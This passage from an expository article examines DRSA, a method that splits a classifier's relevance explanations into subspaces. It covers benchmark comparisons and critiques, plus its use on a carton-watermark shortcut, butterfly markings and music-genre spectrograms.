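For whitened data, this is the sum of the directions' kurtosis plus a constant. Kurtosis measures how heavy the tails of a distribution are, and one form of ICA maximises it to find independent signals. The DRSA experiments meet none of these conditions, so the result shows where the method comes from but doesn't guarantee that the subspaces are independent. Whitening also puts all directions on the same scale. Without it, DRSA needs another way to stop one subspace from dominating, which is why it uses the power of 0.5.

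### Four subspaces against the baselines

To test a division into subspaces, Chormai and colleagues extended patch-flipping to several heatmaps. Each of the $K$ heatmaps ranks the image patches, and at every step the researchers remove the next patches from all $K$ rankings together. The network's output falls faster if the heatmaps mark different pieces of evidence, because those pieces are removed at the same time. If the heatmaps are identical, they all rank the same patches next, so using several has no advantage over using one.

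They used $K = 4$ and compared DRSA with four other divisions:

- **Random subspaces** come from a random orthogonal matrix.
- **DSA** is DRSA with the context vector replaced by the activation vector. In the earlier example with $a = (3, 1)$ and $c = (0, 2)$, DSA would favour channel 1, which the model ignores.
- **NetDissect** matches each channel to a labelled concept, such as an object, a material or a colour. It compares the places where the channel is most active with areas that people have marked in a large image collection. Channels with the same label form a subspace.
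- **IBD**, short for interpretable basis decomposition, trains a classifier for each labelled concept and expresses the network's final weights for a class as a sum of the resulting concept directions.

The table gives the AUPC, where lower is better.

| Network and attribution method | Undivided | Random | NetDissect | IBD | DSA | DRSA | Largest error bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 (TorchVision), LRP | 5.97 | 4.07 | 3.36 | – | 3.20 | 2.81 | ±0.20 |
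| VGG16 (NetDissect), LRP | 4.98 | 3.47 | 3.03 | – | 2.80 | 2.53 | ±0.16 |
| NFNet-F0, LRP | 3.75 | 3.39 | – | – | 1.96 | 1.96 | ±0.08 |
| VGG16 (TorchVision), Shapley | 5.54 | 2.96 | 3.30 | – | 2.76 | 2.52 | ±0.25 |
| VGG16 (NetDissect), Shapley | 5.20 | 2.78 | 3.03 | – | 2.64 | 2.45 | ±0.21 |
| ResNet18, LRP | 3.60 | 3.23 | – | 2.57 | 2.40 | 2.16 | ±0.40 |

Random subspaces score much better than the undivided explanation, although there is no reason to expect them to match any concept. This is probably because each step can remove up to four times as many patches when the four rankings differ. It is therefore fairer to compare DRSA with random subspaces than with the undivided explanation.

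DRSA scored best in five settings and tied with DSA on NFNet-F0. Its lead over DSA clearly exceeded the error bars only for the two VGG16 networks with LRP. The lead was about the size of the error bars with Shapley values, which the researchers could compute for only ten images per class, and smaller than the error bars on ResNet18. DSA alone achieved most of the improvement over random subspaces in all four LRP settings. On the TorchVision VGG16, for example, DSA lowered the score by 0.87, and including the model's response lowered it by a further 0.39. The two generalised means contributed more to the improvement than the context vector did.

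The NetDissect comparison is less even than it looks. NetDissect normally discards a match if the overlap between a channel's activity and the labelled area is too small. Chormai and colleagues dropped this threshold so that every channel would have a label. In the layer they used, the TorchVision VGG16 then had 114 concepts, only 51 of which would have met the threshold. The layer's 512 channels are spread over these 114 concepts, so four NetDissect concepts cover about 18 channels on average, while DRSA's four subspaces cover the whole space. With Shapley values, NetDissect did worse than random subspaces.

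On the two VGG16 networks, DRSA generally beat DSA at three different layers, and in most configurations with 2, 4, 8 or 16 subspaces.

Two further measures look at the heatmaps directly, without removing anything:

$$\text{Separability} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_p \max_k R_{pk} - \max_k \sum_p R_{pk}\Big], \qquad \text{Peakness} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_k \max_p R_{pk}\Big].$$

Separability adds up the highest relevance that any concept has at each pixel, then subtracts the total relevance of the strongest single concept. It is zero if all the heatmaps are the same. Peakness adds up the highest value in each heatmap. On NFNet-F0, where the AUPC scores tied, DRSA had a separability of 1.94 and DSA 1.13, and DRSA's peakness was also higher. DRSA's heatmaps were more distinct, but removing the patches they marked did not lower the output faster than with DSA.

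Separability also increases when heatmaps cancel each other. With two pixels and two concepts, the heatmaps $(3, 0)$ and $(0, 3)$ have a separability of $6 - 3 = 3$, while $(5, -2)$ and $(-2, 5)$ have a separability of $10 - 3 = 7$, although both pairs add up to the same ordinary heatmap. Since the DRSA objective also ignores negative relevance, a high separability may partly reflect evidence that one subspace adds and another subtracts.

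### Separate places and separate meanings

AUPC and separability both give better scores to heatmaps that highlight different places. Chormai and colleagues state the underlying assumption that, in convolutional networks, "semantic patterns in the input are spatially separate". This fits a ball and a court, but not a zebra's shape and stripes, which occupy the same pixels. A method that perfectly separated stripes from shape could produce two overlapping heatmaps and score badly, while one that only divided the zebra into two halves could score well.

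Of the 50 ImageNet classes, zebra showed the largest gain from DRSA on the TorchVision VGG16. In the main text, Chormai and colleagues describe its concepts by meaning, as the animal's shape, its texture and its surroundings. In the supplement, they describe the four subspaces mostly by location, as the body, the legs, the top part of the body, and other features. The heatmaps alone do not show which description is right.

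Grobrugge (2025) warns in *Towards Human Understandable Multi Dimensional Concept Discovery* that people reading heatmaps tend to find what they already expect. That is also a reason for some caution about the examples in the DRSA paper. To choose pictures such as the basketball one, the researchers drew 1,000 random sets of images and kept the set with the highest DRSA objective. This is a sensible way to show all four subspaces, but it favours pictures in which the subspaces separate clearly.

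Testing what a subspace means would require labelled concepts. *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models* (2026) proposes such a test with two criteria. A concept's subspace is pure if a classifier cannot use it to predict a different concept, and it has low interference if erasing it leaves the other concept's representation intact. Neither criterion depends on location in the image. The framework does not address DRSA directly, but its criteria could show whether a "stripes" subspace also carries information about shape.

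The spatial assumption is harder to apply to sound, since the instruments in a piece of music play over one another. In *Disentangled Explanations for Neural Network Predictions on Audio Data*, a master's thesis supervised by Müller and Montavon, Harck (2024) applied DRSA itself to a network that recognises musical genres. On the thesis's companion page, *Evaluation of Findings*, a subspace fitted to hip-hop fails to pick out the low frequencies in jazz. Harck takes this as a sign that the subspaces respond to rhythm and dynamics as well as to a frequency band. If so, they differ in meaning rather than just location, although the subspace may simply not transfer between genres.

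### Concepts that are not at right angles

DRSA requires orthogonal subspaces, but a network's concepts may not be orthogonal. In *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025) learned directions for labelled attributes in celebrity portraits. Attributes that often occur together, such as "beard" and "necktie", had similar directions. If two such directions are 60 degrees apart, a subspace that contains one also contains at least a quarter of the other's squared length. Relevance that belongs to the necktie can then appear in the beard's subspace.

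The same experiments also offer some support for orthogonality. Erogullari and colleagues added a penalty that pushed the directions towards right angles,

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CAV}} + \alpha\, \lVert CC^\top - I \rVert^2,$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CAV}}$ measures how well the directions fit the labels and the rows of $C$ are the concept directions. After 300 rounds of training, the directions were almost perfectly orthogonal, yet they still distinguished images with and without each attribute nearly as well as before. The network seems to have had enough room for orthogonal versions of these concepts. This evidence bears on DRSA without testing it: the directions came from labels, and the penalty left them free to trade some orthogonality for a better fit. DRSA has no labels and cannot make that trade.

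Chormai and colleagues justify the constraint by its two guarantees: conservation, and no negative shares when the model's response points the same way as the activations. But the researchers also showed how to do without it. IBD's directions are not orthogonal, so for that baseline they replaced the transpose in the virtual layer with a pseudo-inverse, a substitute for the inverse when a matrix has none. The relevance of concept $k$ becomes

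$$R_k = (u_k^\top a)(u_k^+ c),$$

where $u_k^+$ is the matching row of the pseudo-inverse. These relevances still add up to the total if one includes the remainder outside the concept directions. The second guarantee no longer holds.

Two of DRSA's creators, Müller and Montavon, have since worked on a method that uses neither orthogonality nor hidden layers. Schnake, Schöppenthau and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries*, describe each input as a sum of a few dictionary elements, such as edges at particular angles or known waveforms, and then attribute the prediction to those elements. The dictionary can contain more elements than the input has dimensions, so closely related concepts can each have their own entry. Schnake and colleagues object that users cannot steer DRSA towards the concepts they care about, and that it depends on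 the "tenuous assumption" that patterns found without labels will match an expert's concepts.

That argument is about design, and the paper does not test it, since its experiments on removing false cues from images do not include DRSA as a baseline. By the paper's own ratings, users can steer a dictionary put together by experts, but it will not discover new concepts. A dictionary learned from data can discover them, but users cannot steer it, which is also the paper's objection to DRSA.

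### How many subspaces

The user chooses the number of subspaces, $K$, and the size of each. Chormai and colleagues gave all four subspaces the same number of dimensions, 128 each in VGG16, although nothing suggests that a court and a ball need the same number. The objective also discourages empty subspaces. If three of four subspaces are equally good and the fourth has no relevance, the score is $(3/4)^2$, or 56%, of the score for four good ones. DRSA may therefore divide a class's relevance among four subspaces even when the network recognises the class by two kinds of evidence.

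The tests with 2 to 16 subspaces show that DRSA's advantage over DSA does not depend on one value of $K$, but they don't establish which value is right for a given class. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025), which uses a different algorithm to divide activations into orthogonal subspaces without labels, suggests, as future work, that a hierarchy of subspaces might help. With a hierarchy, "player" could split into outfit and face without changing the division between player and court.

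Kumar and Ahuja (2025) argue in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* that earlier methods for finding concepts without labels set the number of concepts arbitrarily. They propose choosing the number by faithfulness, meaning how well the explanation reproduces what the model computes. Their metric, SURF, combines the concepts in a simple linear formula and measures how closely the result matches the model's outputs for all classes, not just the predicted one.

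### Doubts about the test itself

Kumar and Ahuja also reject tests that delete evidence and measure how much the output falls. It is unclear how to delete one concept completely without disturbing others, and a picture with holes or filled-in patches may be unlike anything the network was trained on, so the network's response may mean little. Kumar and Ahuja do not examine DRSA, but they do examine MCD, which relies on a test that fills the holes from their surroundings, much as DRSA's does. Chormai and colleagues removed patches from a full image rather than adding them to an empty one, because the gaps are then easier to fill convincingly. This reduces the problem but does not eliminate it.

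Conservation does not answer this objection, since random subspaces conserve relevance too. As a sanity check, Kumar and Ahuja test whether a measure gives worse scores to explanations built from random concepts. Extended patch-flipping passes a basic version of this check, since DRSA scored better than random subspaces in all six settings. But NetDissect's subspaces, which have some connection to labelled concepts, scored worse than random ones in two of them.

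The benchmark also lacks a strong competitor. DSA came closest to DRSA, but Chormai and colleagues created it themselves by removing one part of their method. The only published rivals were NetDissect and IBD, both of which start from a fixed list of labelled concepts. *CRAFT* (2022) needs no labels and uses non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates a table of activations as a product of two smaller tables without negative entries:

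$$A \approx U W^\top, \qquad U \ge 0,\; W \ge 0 .$$

Here $A$ has one row per image patch, each column of $W$ is a concept, and $U$ records how much of each concept a patch contains (this $U$ is not DRSA's orthogonal matrix). Concepts can only add to one another and need not be orthogonal, so *CRAFT* avoids two of the difficulties above. But its approximation leaves an error, and it requires non-negative activations, which VGG16 has in the layer tested but NFNet-F0 does not. Chormai and colleagues mention in their review of earlier work that this kind of factorisation can represent a network more faithfully than clustering. They did not include it in their comparison, so their results don't show whether DRSA is better than factorisation, even on VGG16.

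## What DRSA has been used for

Chormai and colleagues applied DRSA to two problems, correcting a classifier that relied on watermarks and finding out which markings a network uses to tell butterflies apart. Harck applied DRSA to music in a master's thesis at the Technical University of Berlin. All three uses involve convolutional networks, although the method should work with any network whose predictions an attribution method can explain. There seem to be few other uses so far. Chormai and colleagues' distillation method uses PRCA instead.

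### A watermark that means "carton"

A Clever Hans effect occurs when a model relies on a cue that happens to accompany the right answer. The name comes from a horse that people once believed could do sums. Ordinary testing often misses these effects because the cue usually appears in the test images too, so a model that relies on it still scores well.

Many training images in the ImageNet class "carton" have a watermark in Chinese characters across the middle, and the TorchVision VGG16 partly recognises cartons by these characters. Earlier researchers discovered this with spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which groups images with similar heatmaps so that a person can inspect a few from each group.

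Chormai and colleagues fitted four DRSA subspaces to the carton class. The heatmaps of subspace 4 clearly marked the watermark's characters wherever the watermark was prominent, and those of the other three did not. To measure how well subspace 4 detects watermarks, they took 100 carton images that they had not used for fitting and found by eye that 42 had the watermark. They then scored each image by its positive relevance through subspace 4.

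The AUROC was 0.909. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen watermarked image scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. SpRAy sorted the heatmaps into four clusters and scored each image by its distance from a cluster's centre. The best cluster reached an AUROC of 0.842.

With 100 images, each of these figures has a standard error of roughly 0.03 to 0.04, so chance could explain a good part of the gap. The comparison favoured SpRAy in one respect, because the researchers reported its best-scoring cluster but had picked subspace 4 by looking at heatmaps. But they also replaced SpRAy's usual clustering algorithm with K-means and used only four clusters. The most typical images in two of the clusters all had the watermark, so a score based on either cluster alone may have missed some watermarked images.

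Chormai and colleagues expect DRSA's lead over SpRAy to be larger when the cue's position varies between images, but they did not test this. SpRAy compares heatmaps position by position, whereas a DRSA subspace is a pattern of channel activity that can occur anywhere in the image. The carton watermark is usually in the centre, which suits SpRAy.

### Taking the watermark out of the score

Because the subspaces' relevances add up to the total, there is a simple way to correct the classifier: compute the class score as usual, then subtract the part that came through the bad subspace. In practice, subspace 4 also carried some evidence unrelated to the watermark, much of it negative. The researchers therefore subtracted only the excess over the subspace's average relevance:

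$$f_{\text{refined}}(x) = f(x) - \max\big(0,\; R_4(x) - \mathbb{E}[R_4]\big),$$

where $f$ is the score for "carton" and the average runs over training images of cartons. Suppose the average is 2, and a watermarked picture of a crate scores 15 for "carton" and 12 for "crate", with 7 of the 15 coming through subspace 4. The correction removes 5, which lowers "carton" to 10, and "crate" wins. A picture with a relevance of 1 through subspace 4 would keep its original score.

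The correction is only partial. Many of the carton images used to compute the average have watermarks, so the formula leaves in as much watermark evidence as a typical carton image has. The formula also assumes that removing the evidence in subspace 4 would lower the score by $R_4$. LRP does not guarantee this, because the layers above respond nonlinearly.

To test the correction, the researchers chose the four classes that VGG16 most often confuses with cartons: crate, envelope, packet and safe. They pasted watermarks from the training images, at half opacity, onto 25% of the validation images in these four classes. Accuracy across the five classes fell from about 82% to 76%. The correction recovered 3.6 percentage points, a little over half of the loss. The corrected model did as well as the original on clean images, and its advantage grew when half of the non-carton images had watermarks.

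Most of the errors that the watermarks add are pictures wrongly labelled "carton", so anything that lowers the carton score might help. The researchers also tried subtracting each of the other three subspaces. Subtracting subspace 4 gave the highest accuracy, which suggests that the gain comes specifically from removing the watermark evidence.

They also compared the correction with deep feature reweighting, an established remedy that retrains only the last layer. They pasted watermarks onto training pictures of the other four classes, so that the characters no longer pointed to "carton", and trained a new last layer on the result. This recovered 4.8 points. The method worked better when a larger share of the retraining pictures had watermarks, so the user has to choose a proportion.

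Retraining was slightly more accurate, but it requires a cue that can be added to pictures at will, which is easy with a watermark and much harder with a cue that is part of the scene. The DRSA correction needs no altered pictures and leaves the network's weights unchanged, but each new prediction requires an extra backward pass to compute $R_4$.

### Who recognises the bad subspace?

Fitting the subspaces doesn't require anyone to label images by the strategy the network uses or to make artificial examples, so Chormai and colleagues call their approach "purely unsupervised". The correction still depends on someone looking at the heatmaps and deciding that subspace 4 is the one to remove, though this takes far less work than labelling hundreds of images.

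The judgement was also unusually easy here because an earlier study had reported the watermarks. Someone who didn't know about them might mistake the characters for printing on the box. A harder test would give people several networks, some with a planted cue, and count how often they pick the right subspace, much as the user study of CRP did with black borders. Checking all of ImageNet would also take a lot of work, since four subspaces for each of its 1,000 classes would make 4,000 to inspect.

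Other cues look less out of place than a watermark. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) describes a classifier for blond hair that learns to use a person's sex, because its training data contain few blond men. Most people would not see a heatmap that marks part of a face as a sign of a mistake. The same paper points out that attribution methods can miss some false strategies, such as sensitivity to rotation or other geometric transformations. DRSA would miss them too, because it can only divide up the relevance assigned by the attribution method.

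### Six kinds of butterfly

The carton study was meant to find a fault in the network. Chormai and colleagues also used DRSA to find out what a network they trusted had learned about butterflies. They chose NFNet-F0, the most accurate of their ImageNet networks at 82%, and six kinds of butterfly: admiral, ringlet, monarch, cabbage, sulphur and lycaenid. They took 125 training images of each kind and fitted eight subspaces to all six classes together, so that different kinds could share a subspace.

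To link subspaces to classes, they used a rule based on quantiles. Subspace $k$ is specific to class $\omega$ if

$$Q_{0.75}[R_k \mid \omega] > Q_{0.85}[R_k].$$

The left-hand side is the relevance that a quarter of the images in class $\omega$ exceed, and the right-hand side is the relevance that only 15% of all the butterfly validation images exceed. So for a class to match a subspace, about a quarter of its images must be among the top 15% overall. The threshold is this low because a marking may be visible in only some of the pictures, for instance when the butterfly has its wings open. With six classes of equal size, no more than three can match the same subspace.

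The rule produced ten matches. These are the ones whose patterns the researchers described:

| Subspace | Butterflies | Pattern in the heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ringlet, sulphur | Yellow surfaces |
| 4 | Monarch, admiral | White dots |
| 5 | Monarch | Orange and black wing texture |
| 7 | Admiral | Orange wing pattern |
| 8 | Ringlet | Dotted wing pattern |

The other three subspaces matched the cabbage butterfly, so none matched the lycaenid. The shared patterns are the most interesting part because an ordinary heatmap could not reveal them. It might mark the wings of both a monarch and an admiral, but it would not show that the network uses the same white dots for both and different orange patterns to tell them apart.

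One weakness of the matching rule is that it compares relevances across classes, although each image's relevance is computed from the score for its own class. Chormai and colleagues note elsewhere that the outputs for different classes often have different scales. A butterfly class with generally high scores would tend to have high relevance in every subspace, and could match more subspaces for that reason alone.

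The researchers present the study as an illustration, and the patterns they found, such as the monarch's white dots and the admiral's orange bands, are already in field guides. This is reassuring as a check on the method, but calling such patterns discoveries would require more evidence. The names in the table come from looking at heatmaps. To test them, an experimenter would have to paint over the white dots and see whether the relevance of subspace 4 falls for both species. The same subspaces should also appear from other random starting points and in other accurate networks, and perhaps with six or ten subspaces instead of eight.

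Even then, the result would describe what a network uses to sort photographs. To make it a finding about butterflies, someone would have to measure the pattern on specimens or on pictures from another source, and an entomologist would have to confirm that it was new. Chormai and colleagues planned to apply their methods to complex scientific data, where a new pattern would be worth that effort.

### Subspaces one can listen to

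Harck's thesis tests DRSA on music spectrograms, pictures with time along one axis and frequency along the other, for which ordinary heatmaps are especially hard to read. The network takes a spectrogram of three seconds of music and assigns it to one of ten genres. It has five convolutional layers followed by three ordinary ones. Harck trained it on GTZAN, a popular collection of about 100 half-minute excerpts per genre. It reached 82.5% accuracy, compared with around 92% for the best systems the thesis cites.

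For each genre, Harck fitted subspaces to 9,600 pairs of activation and context vectors, then turned the results into sound. The procedure keeps the strongest tenth of a subspace's heatmap, blurs it slightly and uses it as a mask on the original spectrogram. This kind of spectrogram lacks phase, the position of each sound wave in its cycle, so Harck used the original recording's phase to turn the masked spectrogram back into sound. The whole process takes less than a second.

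One hip-hop subspace sounded like the vocals and another like the drums, while the other two seemed to pick out the kick drum. For jazz, Harck heard a cymbal, the main melody and the bass line, and found the fourth subspace hard to interpret. The audio for the undivided explanation sounded much like the original song with some parts missing, so dividing it made it more informative to a listener. But the clips are filtered versions of the real recording, so if two instruments sound at the same time and frequency, both come through the mask, even if the network responds to only one.

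#### A check with known ingredients

No list exists of the concepts a network should find in music, so Harck also built artificial sounds. Each of two classes had four characteristic sounds, such as a pulsing bass or a rising sawtooth tone. Harck combined up to four of these with five random sounds and some noise, then trained a smaller network that distinguished the two classes 99.9% of the time. Visitors can hear the subspaces on the thesis's companion page, *Explanations on Synthetic Data*.

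In the first class, DRSA separated three of the four characteristic sounds into their own subspaces. The fourth shared a subspace with the pulsing bass, and the remaining subspace seemed to respond to some relation among the other three sounds. Harck suspects that the network hardly used the fourth sound, which had little relevance in the ordinary heatmap and resembled the random sounds.

If so, DRSA correctly gave it no subspace of its own. A list of ingredients shows what is in the sound, but not what the network relies on. Harck also matched subspaces to sounds by looking and listening. The ingredients were available separately, so scoring how well each heatmap overlaps with each sound would have made the test stricter.

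#### Patch-flipping and swapped genres

Harck repeated the patch-flipping test on the music network. He replaced patches of the spectrogram with zeros because filling them in from their surroundings had introduced false cues, and because the network had already seen zeroed-out regions during training. The undivided explanation scored 0.975, where lower is better. The table shows the scores with four subspaces.

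| Convolutional layer | Random | DSA | DRSA | Largest error bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.747 | 0.709 | 0.696 | ±0.099 |
| 2 | 0.702 | 0.613 | 0.599 | ±0.092 |
| 3 | 0.625 | 0.596 | 0.583 | ±0.079 |
| 4 | 0.561 | 0.540 | 0.537 | ±0.066 |
| 5 | 0.538 | 0.523 | 0.534 | ±0.062 |

DRSA had the lowest score at four of the five layers, but its lead over random subspaces exceeded the error bar only at the second layer. At the fourth layer, which produced the hip-hop and jazz examples, the lead was 0.024. Harck suggests that random subspaces may differ only in tiny details, which are still enough to make them rank different patches first. On this measure, the music results give little support to the clear differences that Harck heard.

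In a further experiment, which gave stronger results, Harck divided each genre's explanations with the subspaces of all ten genres in turn and measured how much each division improved on the undivided explanation. Every genre did best with its own subspaces. Metal did next best with the blues and rock subspaces, and reggae did worst with the classical ones.

*Evaluation of Findings* presents this as proof that DRSA learns concepts specific to each class, rather than simply splitting the music into low, middle and high frequencies. The experiment does make it unlikely that DRSA uses the same split for every genre. But DRSA fitted each set of subspaces to its own genre, so an advantage on that genre is expected, and frequency bands adjusted to each genre could also produce it.

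Rock was the exception, because none of the ten sets of subspaces improved much on the undivided explanation, and the blues subspaces did almost as well as rock's own. Harck attributes this to mislabelled tracks in GTZAN's rock category, which are known to include blues and country. A simpler cause could be that Harck measured improvement as the difference between two patch-flipping scores. If the network gives rock low scores, both patch-flipping scores are small and so is their difference, however good the subspaces are. Dividing the improvement by the undivided explanation's score would help to distinguish between the two possible causes.
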